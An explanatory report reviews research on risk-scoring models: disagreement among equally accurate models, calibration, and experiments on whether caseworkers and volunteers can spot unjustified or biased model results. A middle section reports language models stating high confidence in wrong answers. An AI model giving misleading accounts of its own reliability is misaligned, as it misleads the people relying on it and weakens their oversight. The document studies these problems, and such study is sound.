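| Task | People whose risk could change by 20 points or more under some rival | Largest share whose risk changed that much under any single rival |
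|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The first column looks alarming partly because the search could use a different rival model for each person. The second column shows that replacing the agency's model with any single rival would change far fewer scores by that much. But a person who wants to contest a score has good reason to ask about the first column, because it shows whether an equally defensible model could have scored them very differently.

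People with unusual records and people whose original risk was near 50% were more exposed to a change in their estimated risk. In the rearrest data, at least one rival model could change the estimate by 20 points or more for 98% of Hispanic people, 49% of white people and 39% of Black people. An overall calibration figure wouldn't show this difference.

Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's scores to fit observed outcomes, doesn't always make competing models agree more often. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, applied three recalibration methods to sets of similarly accurate models on nine credit datasets. In five datasets where the models were poorly calibrated, recalibration made their decisions agree more often. In two small datasets where they were already well calibrated, it increased both calibration error and disagreement.

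Cavus suggests that the adjustments fitted random noise because the small datasets provided only 200 to 264 records for fitting them. A lender could also try several methods and keep the one that gave a particular applicant the result the lender wanted, with little effect on its overall figures.

### Which group counts for one person

A calibrated score of 30% describes a group, but a person belongs to many groups. An insurer could estimate a woman's chance of dying within a year from the death rate among women her age, people with her blood pressure, or people in her job, and get a different answer each time. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem.

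Hu uses this problem against a common defence of calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In Hu's invented example, a risk score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% risk:

| Group | Share positive among members who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
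| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

Choosing the narrowest group doesn't settle Emily's risk. The group that puts it at 70% could be narrowed further using her job, address and medical history. Each added detail makes the group smaller, until it contains too few people for anyone to estimate a rate.

A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score of 8 only if race is the right way to group her, and Hu finds that defenders of calibration give no argument for this. If they had a method for finding each person's right group, they could look up that group's rate directly and would no longer need the assurance calibration is supposed to provide. Multicalibration adds groups and may make the scores more accurate, but it doesn't establish which group is right for Emily.

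This is a strong objection to using calibration to guarantee each person fair treatment, but it matters much less to a manager planning reviews. If the city's scores are calibrated, a manager who has 500 claims scored 30% reviewed should find about 150 errors, and doesn't need to know the right reference class for any claimant.

The difference should affect what the city writes to claimant A. The city can check the statement "About 30% of the claims we flag contain an error." Telling A "There is a 30% chance that your claim is wrong" also assumes that the flagged claims are the right group to compare A with.

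### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues accept that data can't reveal one person's true probability. They argue that two people who accept the same data still needn't put up with two models that disagree widely, because the disagreement itself shows where to look for a mistake. Their procedure works like this:

1. Find the people to whom the two models give clearly different risks.
2. Separate those for whom the first model gives the higher risk from those for whom the second does.
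3. Find the actual share of positives in each group. Where the models' averages are far apart, at least one must be wrong.
4. Shift the wrong model's scores for that group so that their average matches the outcomes.
5. Compare the models again, and repeat until they agree for nearly everyone.

Suppose two models score 10,000 past claims. For 2,000 of them, the first model gives an average risk of 40% and the second gives 10%. Recorded errors appear in 12% of those 2,000 claims, so the first model's average is much too high. Lowering each of those scores by 28 percentage points reduces the first model's Brier score across all 10,000 claims by 0.2 × 0.28², or about 0.016.

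If the models differ by more than ε on a share α of people, a correction can always lower one model's Brier score by at least

α × ε² / 8

A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how complex the models are.

This doesn't contradict the results of Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who compared only models of one type. The corrections can produce a model of a different type, which may be harder for a caseworker to read. For example, a city that began with a one-line rule could end up with that rule plus a long list of exceptions.

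The procedure guarantees that two models agree, but not that they are right. Two models trained on the same skewed records could agree perfectly and be wrong about the same neighbourhoods. A third model might disagree with both.

Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection about a man called Kasey. Suppose the two models are within one percentage point of each other for 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Then the researchers can say nothing about his true probability. They reply that an agency can treat such people differently because there are so few of them. It could send Kasey's case to a panel of experts, or use whichever score is better for him.

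That seems a good policy, and an agency could adopt part of it without the full procedure. The city could train a second model, compare the two models' scores for every flagged claim, and have an experienced caseworker read the files where the scores differ most.

### When a language model states its own confidence

Language models can attach a percentage to an answer too, if the user asks for one. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested whether such percentages are reliable. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that developers couldn't train models on them. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds:

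- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that a model would have no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day

Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was correct. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

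| | Correct answers | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than they would have had by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time, although all of them answered more than half the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, mainly because it often stated 80% confidence or more in wrong answers. It was also one of the newer models, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better calibration.

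The researchers call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated because of its Brier score, but that score also rewards correct answers. The volunteer did best on expected calibration error, and GPT-5 Standard did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6. The differences at the top are small, and a single volunteer can't represent people in general.

Newer models can still give misleading confidence percentages on an unfamiliar task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. With no further context, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average stated confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average stated confidence of 88%.

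Across the matching conditions, five of the six models were no more likely to be right when they stated higher confidence, and some were less likely. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they contradict a stereotype, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary writing. But hiring software also has to judge people from how they write, and a recruiter could not spot such a mistake from the stated percentage.

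A model may contain better information about its accuracy than the percentage it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three small open models and found a pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked how often the models answered correctly. A separate pattern determined the models' stated confidence and was almost unrelated to the first. Using the first pattern to adjust the stated percentages improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This took access to the models' internal activity, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

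Such a company can still test the percentages on its own work. A benefit office, for example, could run the model on a few hundred randomly chosen past claims that staff have already checked and count how many of the answers marked "90% sure" were right. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

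## Whether people can tell a justified result from a clear display

A caseworker who opens claimant A's file has only the chart, the file and a few minutes. She can't retrain the model or run it on thousands of other claims. Researchers test how well people judge models under these conditions by giving participants a model's results, usually including some wrong ones, and recording what they do.

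### What the experiments measure

Papers on this subject often use the word "trust" loosely. They report at least five different things:

- Understanding is whether people can explain how the model reached a result, or predict what it will do next.
- Stated trust is how much people say they trust the model, usually on a numbered scale.
- Agreement is how often people's own answers match the model's.
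- Over-reliance is how often people accept the model's answer when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, contrast it with under-reliance, which is rejecting a correct answer.
- Fault-finding is whether people notice that something is wrong and can say what it is.

A rise in stated trust or agreement is no evidence of better judgment. Suppose a model gives verdicts on 100 claims and 80 of them are right. Caseworkers can accept each verdict or reverse it, first without a chart and then with one:

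| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (over-reliance) | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 92% |
| Correct final decisions | 80% | 80% |

The chart raised agreement by 12 points but did not improve the decisions. The caseworkers also became worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Without the chart, they accepted 87.5% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. The chart narrowed that gap from 37.5 points to 15.

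People's accuracy can rise without their getting better at telling whether a model's result is justified. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the model alone did better than the people it was helping. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Participants could therefore have improved simply by copying the model more often.

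### An unfair model with impressive details

For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built an indefensible model to predict who will pass the American bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass.

The discriminatory model correctly predicts the result for 93.7% of candidates, but predicting a pass for everybody would be correct for 94.8%. In a set of 20,000 candidates, the model would make about 220 more mistakes. The two methods differ only on Black men, all of whom the model marks as failures. The model gains a correct answer for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed. Since it is less accurate overall, most of the men it marks as failures must have passed.

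The researchers asked 83 participants to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass, and divided them into three groups:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and some background, including the prestigious university whose computer scientists had developed the model.
- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others on every feature and short profiles of three similar candidates.

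All the added details were true, unlike those in some explanations built to mislead, but none showed that the model used only race and gender. Charts for every feature made it look as if the model used grades and test scores too. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model would have failed every Black man.

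People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also over-relied on it more (89.3% compared with 75.3%). The paper gives these figures as shares "of errors", which could mean the model's errors or the participants' own. People who saw everything had an average trust rating of 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw least.

Nobody fully identified the rule. Three people, one in each group, were partly right, for example by naming race and family income. In the group given the fewest details, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

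Participants failed to work out the rule, which isn't surprising because they had only eight predictions to work from. It would have been sensible to say that the display left out important information. Eight people in the group with the fewest details said this, more than in either of the other groups, although none of the groups had that information.

The study's results on fairness are weaker than those on agreement. The groups did not differ significantly on three of the four fairness questions, those on gender, general bias and ethics. On race, the group with the fewest details rated the model's fairness 3.9 out of 7, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. This difference was significant (p = 0.035), but one such result among four questions could be due to chance. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed real differences on the other three questions.

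Some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable. Most candidates pass, and learning that three similar people passed is a reason to expect that this one will, though it doesn't make the model any fairer.

Correll and colleagues call such additions "trust junk", a term they take from earlier work on charts. They also connect their result to research on "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information but can persuade people by looking informative.

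### Readable models and missed mistakes

The details in the bar exam study hid how the model worked. But in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that showing people the model itself can make mistakes harder to catch.

In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model added up weighted features, much like the city's rule for benefit claims. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Some versions of the model used two features and others used eight. All the versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from the presentation.

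People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed those. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference disappeared in the second experiment.

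The researchers then tested people on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights, including the $350,000 per bathroom, still stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model made better estimates than people with it.

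The researchers think the weights gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the strange layout. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated every price before seeing a model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. In the other, a note pointed out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A city could copy both ideas cheaply by having caseworkers read the file before the score and by marking claims unlike most of those in the training data.

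Explanations of single results have a similar record. Bansal and colleagues gave 1,626 people reviews to classify as positive or negative, or logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so nobody could do well just by copying it. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

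In a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting only the words behind the AI's verdict increased people's reliance on its wrong answers. The increase was smaller when the highlights also marked words that favoured the opposite verdict. A caseworker's chart could also show the reasons against a flag alongside the reasons for it.

Experts might do better, but there is little evidence either way. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested 12 dermatology clinicians on photographs of skin conditions and 104 other people on blackjack. The models showed intermediate findings, such as whether a patch of skin was scaly, and some participants could change a finding to see how the verdict would change. These explanations increased agreement with the models but did not significantly improve accuracy. All the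 clinicians had explanations, so only the blackjack test included a comparison group without them.

### Charts that make a bias visible

A chart does help when it shows the fault and people can read it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 818 people charts of a model that recommended loans. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven decisions, including those for a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but got different results.

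The charts came from six existing designs, including LIME and two forms of SHAP. People understood the model best with LIME (a score of 41.2 on the researchers' test) and worst with a design based on if-then rules (23.0). People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). According to the analysis, this was mainly because they noticed more bias, so their lower trust was a sign that the charts were working.

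Correlations like this can have other causes, so the researchers also ran three controlled comparisons. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium:

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each feature's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
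| Use a chart design that makes bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first two comparisons, people sensibly trusted the biased model less when they could see more of how it worked, and trusted the fairer model more. The third is worrying because people trusted the model more with the second chart, even though the model was just as biased with both. A company could choose that design and see an improvement in a survey of its users without making the model any fairer.

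Self-interest had a larger effect than any of these changes. People trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them.

This bias was also easy to find because the model used only a few features, one of them was sex, and most people know that sex discrimination is a problem. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age appeared on the chart. If the model had used occupation as a stand-in for sex, the same kind of chart might have reassured people.

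### Errors in written reasons

Written reasons can be difficult to judge in another way, because a missing step leaves no mark on the page. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one example each. It consisted of a picture and a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and put one kind of error into the rest:

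| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Stated trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row matters because some people report errors even where there are none. Subtracting those false alarms leaves about 24 points for missing steps, compared with 51 for invented details and 54 for contradictions. Missing steps were also the most common error the researchers found in reasoning written by six AI models, where no errors had been planted.

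People who noticed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as the rating for sound reasoning. Finding the error may have made some people distrust the AI, but others may have found it because they disliked the verdict and looked harder.

Confident wording made errors harder to notice. People reported an error 40.5% of the time when the text used words such as "definitely" and "clear", and 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". Average trust hardly differed, so asking people how much they trusted the text would not have revealed the effect.

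These figures may overstate how well a recruiter or caseworker would do, because the researchers asked every participant whether the reasoning contained an error, and few people are asked that at work. Readers can also spot a missing step in the reasoning more easily than an unmentioned influence on the result. A careful reader can see that a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given, but if a hiring model writes a complete argument about experience and leaves out the effect of the applicant's name, the text may have no gap.

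A second AI may not catch the omissions either. When Park and colleagues asked the six models to check the same reasoning, the models found contradictions much more often than missing steps. They caught 31% of missing steps when asked generally to look for errors and 79% when given a list of error types, with a 20% false alarm rate both times. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%.

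### Warnings about a model's limits

Agencies could also tell people in advance where a model goes wrong. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 people in Britain, who judged 15 results from a model that looks for skin cancer. Each result came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a highlighted image.

Participants got one of five introductions. The first had no examples, the second had confident predictions, the third had unconfident ones, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth had one of each and a warning that turning, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same patch of skin could change the model's prediction a great deal.

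The warning had small and inconsistent effects. It did not reliably change how people rated the system as a whole, but it had some effect on their ratings of individual results, mostly in comparison with the introduction that had no examples. Whether the examples showed the model at its best or its worst made no detectable difference.

Ventura and colleagues also measured how far each person's ratings were from the model's actual performance. On this measure, the set of 15 cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in case-by-case trust, and the introduction added about 3%. They conclude that experience matters more than information given beforehand.

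That conclusion seems too strong. The model's actual performance differed between the sets, so the gap between rating and performance would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set of cases accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves. People didn't rate more accurately over the 15 cases either, but they never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

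The study also casts doubt on detailed trust questionnaires. Participants separately rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but the three ratings were highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93).

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance depends on how people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and is not just how people behave around machines. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so the explanation gave people no easier way to check.

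A simplified version of their argument fits in one line. If q is the chance that the model is wrong, B the benefit of correcting a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

q × B > c

Suppose a model is wrong about one claim in ten, and correcting a mistake saves an hour of work later. Checking a claim is then worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes. A display can make checking quicker, but it can also lead people to underestimate how often the model is wrong and stop checking too soon.

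In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. In mazes that took more effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

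This is good evidence that explanations can help, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone who follows a proposed route can see whether it reaches the exit. Checking the explanation also checks the answer. Claimant A's chart is even quicker to check, but adding 2 and 3 only confirms that the sum is right. A note that two payslips in the file cover the same month would be more like the maze, because the caseworker could open both and see whether the claim was wrong.

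Designers can also make people think first, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct answers more often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a good reason not to choose a display based on staff preference.

### People who reject a sound result

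People sometimes trust a good model too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short personal stories about events such as car accidents and operations were true. Half of the stories contained lies. Each story came with a verdict from an invented AI that was right either 89% or 54% of the time, and the researchers told participants how accurate it was.

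Participants answered on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the better AI called a story a lie, they moved an average of 17 points towards truth. When it called a story true, they moved only 3 points towards lie. The researchers suggest that people normally assume others are honest, dislike making accusations, and overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

People also moved further from an accusation when the AI was more confident in it. Some of this could come from the scale, since an answer near the middle is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But the scale would have the same effect on verdicts of truth, and the distance people moved from those didn't grow significantly with the AI's confidence.

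These corrections made the results worse. The better AI alone had an AUC of 0.90, while people using it reached only 0.76. People using the weaker AI reached 0.57, compared with 0.54 for that AI alone, a difference too small to be sure they had added anything.

A benefit office could have the same problem if its caseworkers dismiss well-founded flags because they don't want to suspect anyone. Training that only taught them to distrust the model would then do harm. They need to reject more of the wrong flags without rejecting more of the right ones.

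### Child-welfare workers and their scores

Few researchers have been able to listen to officials discussing a score at work. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years.

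The teams were supposed to discuss the report and reach an assessment before looking at the score. What happened next depended on whether the score matched that assessment:

- If it matched, they accepted it and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's view.
- If it was in the middle of the range, they usually ignored it. One caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."
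- If it contradicted them, they looked for reasons why the model might be wrong and usually kept their decision.

High scores changed only two decisions. The researchers also found no significant statistical association between the scores and the decisions to investigate.

This is very different from the over-reliance in most online experiments, but it isn't necessarily better judgment. Some objections were reasonable, because the model used past records and no information from the current report. A caseworker could therefore set aside a low score if the report described a new injury. Other objections rested on guesses. Caseworkers assumed that the parents' criminal records had raised some scores, although the model didn't use criminal records.

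The workers also overlooked information that could have helped. The screen showed the share of children at each score who were later removed from home, which ranged from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score.

It is also risky for caseworkers to accept every score that agrees with their own judgment. If they and the model both give too much weight to a family's past contact with the agency, the score will match their judgment because of that shared error. The caseworkers will feel more certain, though they have learned nothing new.

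The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. Scores have had a larger effect elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

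The trial is better evidence than a rise in agreement, because it measured what happened to the children afterwards. Part of the fall may be simply because children in foster care no longer live with the people someone might have reported. The trial also didn't test whether supervisors would notice a bad score, only whether having a score helps them on the whole.

### What a better test would plant and measure

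Most of these experiments used paid online volunteers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. A caseworker who uses one model for years might learn its weaknesses or stop looking for them. Low stakes probably matter too. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze studies, so experiments with little at stake may exaggerate it. But in a real agency, fear of missing a dangerous case could make staff more likely to follow high scores.

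Most of the experiments also tested people on answers that are either right or wrong, such as an apartment price or a maze exit, but a claimant needs to know whether a result is justified, and a right result can still be unjustified. When the bar exam model predicts that a white woman will pass, it will usually be right, but its only basis is that she isn't a Black man. A test that counts wrong answers would credit a participant for accepting that prediction.

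The city could run a better test with its own staff and old claims whose outcomes it has already checked, so that no claimant would suffer from a planted fault:

1. Prepare 1,000 files with flags, and plant a fault in 50 of them. If half the files had faults, caseworkers would become far more suspicious than they are at work.
2. Use several kinds of fault. Some flags could depend on the claimant's neighbourhood, some could disappear if an earlier investigation counted for 2 points instead of 3, and some could come from a model trained on investigators' suspicions. In others, the chart could credit the wrong feature.
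3. Give caseworkers different displays at random. Some would see no explanation, some a chart like A's, some a chart with the range of plausible scores, and some a chart with true but irrelevant details.
4. Record which flags they accept, how long they take, and what they think is wrong with the ones they reject.

The main result would be the gap between the share of sound flags that caseworkers accept and the share of faulty flags they accept. If they accept 90% of the sound flags and 60% of the faulty ones, the gap is 30 points. If a new chart raises these figures to 95% and 65%, staff accept more flags of both kinds, but the gap is still 30 points and they are no better at telling sound flags from faulty ones.

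The city should calculate the gap separately for each kind of fault, because caseworkers may spot some and not others. A wrong entry in the chart might be obvious when compared with the file, but a flag from a model trained on investigators' suspicions could look normal in any single file. If caseworkers miss the problem under every display, the city can't rely on their review to catch a model trained to predict the wrong thing.
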